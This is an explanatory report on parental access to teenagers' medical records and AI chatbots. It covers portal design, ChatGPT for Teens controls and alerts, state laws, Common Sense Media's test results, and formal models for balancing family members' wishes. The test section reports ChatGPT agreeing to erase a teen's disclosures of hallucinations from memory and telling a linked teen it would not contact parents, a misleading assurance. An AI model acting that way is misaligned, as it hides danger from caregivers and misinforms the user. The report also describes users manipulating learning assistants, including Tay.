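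A teenager who shares an account with a parent loses the privacy that the separate login was supposed to provide, whatever the parent's reasons. In a small check at the two California hospitals, teenagers whose parents used their accounts were much less likely to write to a clinician about subjects like birth control or mental health. These teenagers may have been holding back, or parents may mostly have used the accounts of teenagers who had no such subjects to discuss.

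### Splitting the record

Hospitals can also try to hide the sensitive parts of a record from a parent's login. *Organizational Perspectives on Technical Capabilities and Barriers Related to Pediatric Data Sharing* (Bedgood, Kuelbs and colleagues, 2022) asked 13 Californian health care organizations in 2021 what their software could separate.

| Kind of sensitive information | Organizations able to separate it, out of 13 |
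|---|---|
| Visit notes | 12 |
| Laboratory results | 11 |
| Imaging results | 8 |
| Entries on the problem list | 6 |
| Medications | 2 |
| Immunizations | 1 |

The organizations agreed on who should see what, but none had managed to build a system that did this. At most of them, a doctor could hide a note about contraception, but the pill still appeared on the medication list. Some systems couldn't apply different settings to parent and patient, so hiding a result from a mother also hid it from her daughter.

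Even where the software can hide a note, a clinician has to remember to label it. At one children's hospital that Lee and colleagues cite, clinicians had marked only 2.3% of notes as sensitive, and reviewers found nothing sensitive in 16% of those. Hiding a note can also reveal something, because Karen will wonder what happened on Tuesday if that day's note is the only one she can't read.

Teenagers and parents interviewed for *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* made the simpler suggestion that the clinician and the teenager decide together what to leave out of the note. This avoids the software problem, but the next doctor who treats the teenager may miss something important.

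Some hospitals have stopped trying to separate teenagers' confidential information from what their parents can see. A Wyoming hospital announced in *My Health Home* that it had switched off its portal for all patients aged 12 to 17 and for their parents, because a parent might see something that state law let the child keep private. That protects a 16-year-old's chlamydia result, but it also stops the mother of a 12-year-old with diabetes from checking his blood tests online.

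### Changing access on a birthday

An age limit is easier to run, since the software needs only a date of birth. In Sweden, Norway and the UK, parents lose access to national record systems when the child is between 11 and 13, and young people can log in from 16. Between those ages, families have to apply for access or, in the UK, discuss it with a clinician.

The US military had a longer gap of five years, during which nobody in the family could open a teenager's full record online. Under the Defense Health Agency's *DHA-Policy Memorandum 23-010* (2023), parents of adolescents could see only appointments, messages, immunizations and allergies online. Jowers (2026) reports in *US Army to address parents’ blocked access to teen medical records* that these limits began when a child turned 13, but the child couldn't log in until 18. A parent who wanted access had to take the teenager to an office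 on base to sign a form. Since November 18, 2026, patients aged 13 to 18 have been able to give their parents permission through the portal, as Kime (2026) reports in *DoD restores parental access to teens' medical records*.

Age limits work worst for seriously ill children, whose parents often manage their medicines and appointments. *Perspectives on Swedish Regulations for Online Record Access Among Adolescents* recommends that clinicians plan with these families before the parents' access ends and help them apply to keep it.

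Finland sets no minimum age for children to decide whether their parents can see their medical records. A clinician assesses whether each child is able to decide, and those who are have chosen to share 96% of the time. By contrast, *Views, Use, and Experiences of Web-Based Access to Pediatric Electronic Health Records* describes an earlier study of a portal that required older teenagers' assent, in which no family applied for unrestricted access. The countries and patients differ, but the results may also differ partly because Finnish children answer a question at a visit, while the other families had to start an application themselves.

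### What nobody has measured

*Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* (Hagström, Hägglund and Blease, 2025) reviews research on whether young people are helped or harmed when they and their parents can read their medical records online. Clinicians worry about this access much more than teenagers who have used it do. In one American survey, 82% of clinicians were concerned about keeping minors' information confidential. But an American institution that opened its portal to minors and parents reported no confidentiality complaints from minors, and 23 teenagers with cancer or blood disorders told interviewers they had no such concerns.

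The review team had also surveyed 218 Swedish portal users aged 15 to 19. About two-thirds said that reading their records had increased their trust in their clinicians, though 26% had taken offense at something in them. Only 7% said someone had opened their record without their consent, but 41% wanted to control who could see it.

This is weak reassurance, because a teenager who distrusts the portal probably won't use it and so won't appear in a survey of users. Hagström and colleagues point out that the young people with the most to lose, such as those with controlling parents or caught in custody fights, are few and hard to reach.

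They found no data on several important questions. Nobody had measured how much anxiety teenagers or parents feel when they read the records, although some had described this anxiety in interviews, and nobody had studied whether reading them contributes to self-harm. Some patients and parents say notes help them remember medicines and appointments, but no study had tested whether teenagers then take their medicine more consistently or miss fewer visits. It is also unknown whether online access makes teenagers avoid care, or whether clinicians make more diagnostic errors when they write less frankly. In one survey of English family doctors, 72% said they already wrote less candidly, or expected to, because patients could read their notes.

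### Logs, defaults and identity checks

A portal's log records which account opened a note, but not who was using the account, so Ip and colleagues had to look for clues in the wording of messages. When parents have their own logins, the log shows their access directly. At one American medical center, almost 94% of young patients had a parent or guardian with a registered account, and those adults made 83% of the log-ins to adolescents' records.

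Software can now detect many parents who send messages from their teenager's account. Liang and colleagues gave messages from teenagers' accounts to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and it recognized 98% of those that parents had written. It also wrongly attributed about 12% of the teenagers' own messages to parents (around 68 of 588). A hospital that locked accounts on that evidence would shut some teenagers out of their own records. The wording of a message can't show whether a teenager willingly gave her mother the password.

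Default settings have caused the largest legal fights. In December 2025, Texas sued Epic, the company behind MyChart, a widely used portal. Healthcare Dive reported that the state objected, among other things, to default settings that limit parents' access when a child turns 12. Epic replied that doctors and health systems make those decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a hospital can change the setting, but Epic's default stays in effect if no one there reviews it.

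The Memorial Hermann system in Texas suggested on its website that state law barred parents from some adolescent records. The Texas Attorney General concluded that the real obstacle was the hospital's technology, and Memorial Hermann agreed to adopt a new system. The federal letter of December 2025 also told hospitals to change any default that wrongly keeps parents out. According to the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records*, the letter changed no law but shows how the agency intends to enforce existing law. Hospitals now risk penalties for withholding too much from parents, and they may still break privacy law if they share records that should stay confidential.

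Stricter identity checks also have drawbacks. In interviews at 58 health systems for *Engaging Adolescents in Using Online Patient Portals*, some participants said their efforts to keep parents out had made enrollment so burdensome that teenagers were less likely to sign up. Correcting old mistakes can require enrolling everyone again. In its *Teen MyChart Access Update*, Pullman Regional told families that every patient aged 13 to 17 with an account would have to reactivate it after June 30, 2026, and that parents might have to set up proxy access again. Even a careful check at enrollment establishes only who opened the account. If Beth later gives Karen her password so that Karen can book a dental appointment, Karen can also read everything else Beth can see in the account.

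## What can parents see and control in today's AI assistants?

Companies can differ widely in what they show parents because the law leaves most of that choice to them, at least once a child turns 13. A parent who links a ChatGPT account to a teenager's can't read any of the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may send the parent a short alert if it thinks the teenager is in serious danger. A patient portal, by contrast, shows a parent the child's record unless someone hides part of it. Amazon shows the owner of an Alexa account much more than ChatGPT shows a linked parent.

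### What the law gives parents

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services aimed at children under 13 and services whose operators know they have users that young. The operator must tell parents what personal information it collects from their child and must normally get their verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can ask to see that information, have it deleted, and refuse further collection.

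The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent before they share a child's information with other companies, unless the service depends on it, and they can't keep the information indefinitely. The rule also covers voiceprints. A company may still answer a child's spoken question without a parent's consent if it uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately, but this exception doesn't cover a speaker that stores what the child said. If Owen asks the kitchen speaker how far away the moon is and the exception applies, there may be nothing left for Karen to review.

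COPPA gives Karen rights over Owen's information but not Beth's, because Beth is 15. It also does little for children who use services that officially exclude them. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that OpenAI's policies address COPPA only by stating that the product isn't intended for younger children. More than half of American children aged 9 to 12 use chatbots, so many of them are probably on services that have no process for their parents to review anything.

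The UK's Children's Code, which applies to everyone under 18, allows parental monitoring but protects children from being monitored in secret. A company that offers parental controls should explain them to the child in language suited to the child's age. If parents can monitor what the child does online or track where the child is, the company should give the child an obvious sign while this is happening. If an assistant let Karen read Beth's chats, it would have to make that clear to Beth.

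California's 2025 law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Neither law requires companies to tell parents anything.

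### California's next law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second California law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, but its main requirements don't take effect until July 1, 2027. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI supported the law. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive, according to a California Assembly analysis.

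Under the California statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, or do both. It may not notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does notify one, it must tell the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead. A company that learns from the conversations that a child has already seriously self-harmed must notify a parent if practicable.

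The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Long-term memory and push notifications will be off, and a child will be able to use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents will be able to block children under 16 from using the chatbot at all. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults will stay in place.

The law also requires companies to tell children with linked accounts, in advance and in plain language, that a parent may hear about signs of danger. It leaves parents free to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law, so Karen might be able to obtain Beth's conversations through a formal request even if no app showed them to her.

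A simple kitchen speaker may be exempt from all of this. California's 2025 law excludes from its definition of a companion chatbot any stand-alone voice-command speaker that doesn't sustain a relationship with its user or tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers is clearly exempt, but one that asks Owen about a worry he mentioned last week might not be.

The new law also deletes the 2025 law's extra duties toward users a company knows to be minors. Most California laws take effect on January 1, so those duties may lapse six months before their replacements begin in July. The suicide protocol for users of all ages will remain.

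### How ChatGPT links a parent to a teenager

In Common Sense Media's survey, 40% of American children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT, far more than named any other chatbot. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and built on them on August 18, 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards within the ordinary app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company applies it automatically to users who say they are between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18.

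Teenagers can use ChatGPT without involving a parent. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission, but the company doesn't check for it at signup. Parents get controls and alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's. To link them, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation by phone or email, and the other accepts it.

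A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If Beth links to Karen, Paul can't change her settings and won't receive alerts about her, although he has the same legal authority. If parents live apart, the one who sends the first invitation could be the only one alerted to an emergency.

Either Karen or Beth can end the link at any time. If Beth ends it, OpenAI notifies Karen, who loses both the settings and the alerts. The link therefore formally depends on Beth's continued agreement, though Karen can still make it a condition of having a phone. When OpenAI identifies that a teenager has turned 18, it ends the link and tells both people.

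### What a parent can set

Once the accounts are linked, the teenager can see these settings but can't change them.

| Setting | What the parent decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Whether to keep extra limits on graphic material, sexual or violent roleplay, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Saved memories | Whether ChatGPT uses what it remembers about the teenager in its answers | On where available |
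| Model improvement | Whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Health | Whether the teenager may connect health data | On where available |
| Voice and images | Whether the teenager may talk to ChatGPT and create pictures | On |
| Web access | Whether ChatGPT Work may browse websites and run code that connects to online services | On |
| Study mode | Whether new chats start with guided tutoring | Off |
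| Study Hours | At what times new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Quiet Hours | At what times the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off |

A parent who links accounts and changes no settings mainly gets alerts. Almost every feature is on by default, and there are no time limits. Under California's law, ChatGPT would instead have to start with long-term memory off and a daily limit on use.

Some settings also do less than their names suggest. Turning off the sensitive-content setting removes only that safeguard and doesn't give the teenager an adult account. Study Hours makes new chats start in study mode, but teenagers can leave that mode during those hours. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it allowed this deliberately after consulting education experts and teenagers. A parent who expects Study Hours to lock study mode on may reasonably feel misled, even though OpenAI's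 help page describes the setting accurately.

OpenAI lets parents control the health feature in ChatGPT without seeing how their child uses it. Karen can switch the feature off, which deletes the health data Beth has connected, but she can't see that data or Beth's conversations about it. She also can't see Beth's other chats or whether Beth is currently using ChatGPT. OpenAI's support staff won't give her a transcript, even after an alert.

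### What triggers an alert

A parental alert is a message an AI product sends a parent when a child's conversation looks dangerous. For alerts about self-harm and eating problems in ChatGPT, OpenAI's systems flag a conversation and trained reviewers assess it. The reviewers may notify the parent if they find a serious self-harm concern, or behavior that could be linked to disordered eating and signal a health problem. The message arrives by email, text or push notification. Alerts are on by default, but OpenAI warns that they can take a few hours to become active after families link their accounts.

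The message contains a brief description of the concern and advice on where to get help. During its testing, the Youth AI Safety Institute received an alert that a prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm." The alert didn't quote the teenager or give the time of the conversation. This resembles what Beth's doctor would tell Karen, who needs to know about the danger but not about the vape. But the doctor would also tell Karen how urgent the danger was and what to lock away, and could answer her questions. A parent who gets an alert at ten at night can't tell whether her daughter wrote the prompt that afternoon or a day earlier.

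Human review also reduces teenagers' privacy, because the reviewers presumably have to read at least some of what a teenager wrote. Strangers at OpenAI may therefore read parts of Beth's conversations that Karen can't see.

OpenAI's help page describes a message to the parent but none to the teenager. Beth might learn of the alert only when Karen knocks on her door. The page lists no exception for teenagers who would be in danger if a parent found out, though California's law will require one. It doesn't mention alerts about drug use, bullying or abuse at home either.

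### When OpenAI closes a teenager's account

On July 13, 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's when it bans the teenager for violent activity. *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which OpenAI updated that day, says these notices aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes the notices as a way to tell parents about something serious while respecting teenagers' privacy.

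OpenAI has since started adding notices for two less drastic measures. A parent may hear that ChatGPT ended a conversation over a serious concern about violence, or that it temporarily suspended the teenager's account. Not every family has these notices yet. OpenAI says the notices may go through a different review process from alerts about self-harm. Only typed conversations in the ordinary chat mode can trigger them, so a teenager's threat in voice mode would not.

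OpenAI sends these notices after it has acted against the teenager, while a self-harm alert doesn't by itself close the account. Suppose a father learns that OpenAI has banned his son over violence. The boy may have threatened a classmate, or a reviewer may have misread a short story. The father can contact support about the notice, but he can't get the transcript. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose violence-prevention company Moonshot advised OpenAI, called telling parents a critical first step when it comes "with a route to more context." For now, the father would have to get most of that context from his son.

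### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Settings and alerts operate around the conversation, while what ChatGPT writes to a teenager depends on the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. In the versions published in 2025, the lowest level consisted of guidelines, which were defaults that a developer or user could change. If Beth asked a homework app built on ChatGPT's models to write her essay, and the developer had told it to give only hints, the developer's instruction would take priority. Neither Beth nor the developer could override OpenAI's firmest safety rules.

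OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: models should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what to expect. Models should also take extra care with subjects including self-harm, drugs, eating disorders and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior." The August 2026 version adds that ChatGPT should avoid romantic language and shouldn't lead teenagers to depend on it emotionally or think it has feelings.

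The Under-18 rules also bar the model from helping a minor hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver, but this rule doesn't require the model to tell the caregiver. If Beth asks how to keep her mother, Karen, from noticing that she has stopped eating, ChatGPT should refuse and urge Beth to talk to Karen.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT sometimes followed this rule. It refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a pediatrician. In another conversation, a tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory.

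ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the teenager's parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. That was perhaps true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI's staff, not the chatbot, decide whether to send an alert. But a teenager would hear it as a promise of privacy. A doctor who said the same thing and then had a colleague call the parents would have broken her word. ChatGPT's answer also fits badly with OpenAI's commitment to be clear about what teenagers can expect.

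The chain of command doesn't rank Karen above Beth, so OpenAI uses their accounts to determine who has authority over whom. If Karen asks ChatGPT to turn off Beth's image generation, ChatGPT proposes the change for Karen to approve. Beth can ask which controls apply to her, but ChatGPT won't change them for her. This works only if each uses her own login. On the family tablet, anyone who opens Karen's account has Karen's authority, just as a parent with a teenager's portal password can see whatever the teenager sees.

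Conversations with several people are harder. OpenAI says it has extended its teen protections to group chats, where Karen and Beth could give conflicting instructions in the same thread. The Youth AI Safety Institute didn't test group chats or voice mode, the two features most like a shared household assistant.

### What Google, Amazon and Meta show parents

Google has focused on letting parents decide whether a young child can use its assistant at all. When it began offering Gemini to children under 13 in 2025, it let parents switch the assistant off through Family Link, its parental control app. It also said it would notify parents the first time their child used Gemini.

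Amazon has long let account holders review requests made to the speakers on their accounts. They can read, play or delete the recordings in the Alexa app. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's recordings indefinitely and failed to honor parents' deletion requests.

In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI, though not the full chats, and to block its AI characters. It suspended teenagers' access to those characters in January 2026 while it worked on a new version. Meta had already said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, and directing teenagers to expert resources instead. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered the company in August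 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those involving chatbots.

Showing parents a list of topics instead of a transcript may protect a child's privacy less than it seems to. If the list on Karen's phone included "pregnancy tests," she could probably guess what Beth had asked about without reading the conversation. Karen would learn very little from a list of ordinary topics, but knowing that she could see it might still make Beth wary of asking anything unusual.

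In the Doyles' house, Karen could have a recording of Owen asking the kitchen speaker about dinosaurs but no access to anything Beth types into ChatGPT. This difference comes from which product each child used, not from Owen being eight and Beth being 15. If Beth asks the speaker a private question while home alone, it may appear in Karen's history too, and so may Paul's questions.

### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens

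On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how quickly alerts would reach parents and how often the system would fail to send them. They promised to find out. In November 2025, an earlier evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute had found delays and other weaknesses in the original parental controls.

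The results came out on October 7, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch, from July 13 to August 17, and repeated the same prompts from August 25 to September 28, for more than 4,000 prompts in total. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer something safer.

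ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians on the review panel judged much of its mental health advice sound. The Institute's main complaint was that ChatGPT often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to outside help.

To measure this, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts in advance and decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of medical or mental health professional, or a general medical service. Testers then checked whether each answer included one.

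| What ChatGPT's answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about 52 of the 201 referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, or 26%. It had missed about 46 before the launch, so the new teen mode was only slightly worse on this measure. Hotline referrals fell more sharply. The share of answers that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, and from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, though the share of answers to the latter that gave some kind of resource stayed at 88%.

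ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of its answers, including at least 40 of the 52 or so without a referral. Telling a girl to speak to her mother didn't count as a resource, but for many worried 13-year-olds it may be the most useful advice. It is much less useful to a teenager whose parents are the problem, or who needs help within minutes.

More troubling, ChatGPT mostly stopped asking questions. Nearly all its answers to these 201 prompts contained one before the launch, but only 13% did afterward. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint, which a clinician would ask to find out how urgent the danger was.

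These comparisons can't show that the teen settings caused the changes. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and late September. It also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Fried that its own, larger-scale data show more hotline information appearing for users under 18 during the same period. OpenAI and the Institute could both be right, because ChatGPT can display hotlines more often if more teenagers bring up a crisis, even if it misses the same share of them. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers needing help whom its model refers to a hotline.

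The two sides also disagree about age prediction. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, ChatGPT did not apply the teen protections during seven days of testing, even though testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI replied that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with weaker protections in the meantime. Seven days was therefore too short to show that the system would never have applied the teen protections. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without full protections after giving her age.

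### Why did the parents get no alerts?

To test the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers played four fictional teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself, and two who had eating disorders. They talked to ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour, and explicitly disclosed the danger within the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

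Alerts did arrive in the longer tests, though not many.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from one linked account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on that subject |

The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could tell it about a suicide plan without her parents getting an alert.

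OpenAI gave the Associated Press a simpler explanation, that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, ABC News, 2026). A company representative told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks that it is connecting a teenager to the right adult (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Once the link is active, the company aims to send alerts in under an hour. OpenAI told the Institute about the delay only after the tests, and then updated its help page.

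The Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation, but the strength of its evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for longer. If OpenAI's system caught half of such conversations, there would still be a one in four chance of getting no alerts from two properly linked accounts. With six, the chance would be one in 64, and the delay would no longer be a convincing explanation for the missing alerts.

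The idea that alerts depend on an account's history has weaker support. The new accounts were on ChatGPT's free tier, while the account that received alerts after the launch was paid, so history wasn't the only difference. OpenAI also didn't start sending eating-disorder alerts until September 10, more than three weeks after announcing them, so earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have triggered one. And an account with hundreds of alarming prompts would probably receive more alerts even if the system evaluated every message separately, because each prompt is another chance to trigger one.

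Even on the most favorable reading, no alert can arrive in the first few hours after a family links its accounts, and a parent may link them because she is worried that night. The Institute says some AI mental health apps for teenagers did better in its tests, with a parent getting a phone call within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure. Those apps are much smaller and serve teenagers who have come for help, so false alarms are probably less of a problem for them than for ChatGPT, which has a billion weekly users.

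The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that some of the institute's money comes from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates, and says that they have no control over its findings. ABC News names OpenAI as one of Common Sense Media's funders. A group that takes OpenAI's money has some reason to go easy on it, which makes the harsh verdict more credible, although OpenAI's competitors may be funding the group too. OpenAI saw a draft before publication and could propose factual corrections.

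As of October, OpenAI had not published data that would let outsiders check how well each feature works. The Institute's test was built mainly to detect when the alert system misses a teenager in danger, rather than when it alarms a family for no reason. It is still unknown how often ChatGPT sends parents false alarms and what happens at home afterward.

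## How can a machine weigh several people's wishes, and how well do current models do it?

OpenAI settles many family conflicts in advance by deciding which account can change a setting and what an alert contains. An assistant that Karen and Beth both talk to will still meet conflicts that no setting covers, and it needs a way to resolve them. Computer scientists have proposed adding up everyone's wishes, learning those wishes from behavior, and comparing the reasons behind them. Each method depends on moral choices that someone must make first.

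### Adding up what everyone wants

Weighing a mother's wishes against her daughter's works the same way for any number of people. In the formula that Yang and colleagues use, *U*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of action *a* to person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. The assistant looks for the action with the highest total:

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

A household assistant may choose only among actions that the rules allow. A precedence rule, such as OpenAI's chain of command, forbids it to put a lower-ranking person's request ahead of a conflicting one from someone higher. An access rule determines who may see which information, whatever anyone asks for.

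Suppose Beth has told the assistant about her panic attacks, and Karen asks it what is wrong. Telling Karen is worth +5 to Karen and −8 to Beth, and silence is worth 0 to both.

| What someone has fixed in advance | Telling Karen | Silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen's weight is 2, Beth's is 1 | 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 | 0 | Tell |
| Equal weights of 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 | Stay silent |
| An access rule protects Beth's conversations | Forbidden at any weights | 0 | Stay silent |
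| A precedence rule puts Karen's requests above Beth's | Allowed | Forbidden at any weights | Tell |

If the assistant uses only weights, it tells Karen whenever her weight is more than 1.6 times Beth's. It would therefore keep this secret if the company set the ratio at 1.5 and reveal it at 1.7. If both rules are in force, the assistant can neither tell Karen nor stay silent without breaking one of them, so someone must decide which takes priority.

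Choosing the scores also involves moral decisions. Beth's −8 describes what she wants. A pediatrician who thought Beth would be better off if her mother knew might replace it with +2, and telling would then score higher whatever the weights. There is also no obvious way to check that one point for Karen means the same as one point for Beth.

Adding the scores is only one way to combine them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) mention an egalitarian alternative, which judges each action by the score of whoever does worst. Under that rule silence is the better option, because telling leaves Beth at −8, while silence leaves nobody below 0.

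The assistant may do better with a third option: telling Karen that it keeps Beth's conversations private and suggesting that she ask Beth, much as Beth's doctor would. If that is worth +3 to Karen and −1 to Beth, it scores higher than both telling and silence under either set of weights, and it breaks no access rule. But the formula only ranks the actions it is given, so someone has to think of this option first.

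### Why family members might exaggerate

So far the assistant has known everyone's scores, but in a real house it would have to learn them. Researchers study this with assistance games, which are mathematical models in which an assistant serves a person without knowing at first what she wants, and learns it from what she does. If the assistant serves only one person, she has every reason to show it her true preferences, because it will use them entirely for her benefit.

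Fickinger and colleagues extend the model to several people who want different things. The assistant tries to maximize their total score, but each person wants the best result for herself, so each may gain by misleading it. In the case of the panic attacks, with equal weights, Karen loses if she honestly reports +5, but if she reports +9, telling wins by one point. Beth can respond by reporting −20. If the company caps scores at 10 in either direction, Karen will report +10 and Beth −10, and the assistant will learn only which side each of them is on.

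A better formula can't fully remove the incentive to misstate one's wishes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that any method of collective choice that doesn't use chance will reward dishonesty in some situations, unless it allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

This gives a new argument for making the account holder the only principal. If only Karen's wishes count, she has no reason to misstate them, and nobody else can gain by misstating theirs. But this works by ignoring everyone else. A simple vote between two options is also safe from manipulation, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so Karen and Paul could outvote Beth on whether they may read her diary.

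Fickinger and colleagues tested the problem in a simulated grid of 30 squares with different features. Two simulated people each showed a robot a route, and the robot inferred from these what the pair wanted. When the two had similar tastes, the person under study did best by showing an honest route. When their tastes were very different, the researchers' software found a misleading route that gave that person a better result.

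A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proves that a computer can efficiently find such misleading behavior for one common learning method. The person exaggerates how much she likes or dislikes something. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

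The follow-up also suggests a remedy in which the assistant learns from choices that have consequences for the person who makes them. Suppose the assistant plans family dinners based on what Owen eats when he chooses for himself. He can exaggerate his love of pizza only by eating pizza on nights when he would rather have something else. If people care enough about these direct consequences, nobody gains by misleading the assistant. Smaller consequences help too. In a vote among three people on three options, a voter could gain from dishonesty for a third of the possible preferences. The share fell to a ninth when each voter also got the option he voted for and cared about that as much as about the group's result.

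This could work for dinners, music and the thermostat, but it is much less useful for secrets. Beth can say that she would be devastated if her mother found out, but she gives up nothing by saying so, even if it is false. Behavior is also a poor guide to a child's interests, because it shows what the child enjoys rather than what is good for them.

### Settling conflicts by argument

The Jiminy Advisor, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, works with reasons instead of scores. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an early version in which each party with a stake in a machine's behavior supplies norms in advance. Each norm specifies what should happen in a given situation and is linked to a value such as privacy or health. The software combines the norms into arguments and works out which arguments defeat which.

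Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

- The parents' norms treat smoking marijuana as bad behavior that they should hear about. Once they know, the house should not call the police.
- The manufacturer wants to do right by its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
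- Under the law, a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should be told about illegal behavior.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.
- The house has observed that the smoking is recreational.

The observation defeats the teenager's argument. The legal argument conflicts with the parents' and manufacturer's arguments, and neither side defeats the other outright. The house can therefore take either of two consistent positions: accept the legal argument and call the police, or accept the other two and leave the matter to the parents.

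The software chooses between them using a ranking of values and a method for comparing groups of values. In the example, legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, a position is at least as good as its rival if, for every value behind the rival, it has one that ranks at least as high. The house calls the police because legality ranks highest. Under another method, the elitist principle, the positions tie because both appeal to health, the lowest value in the ranking.

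If the ranking put the family's autonomy above legality, the democratic principle would leave the matter to the parents. The ranking therefore serves the same purpose as the weights in the sum. Liao and colleagues take it as given, but suggest that users could set it for less critical systems, or that the authorities who certify a product could supply one.

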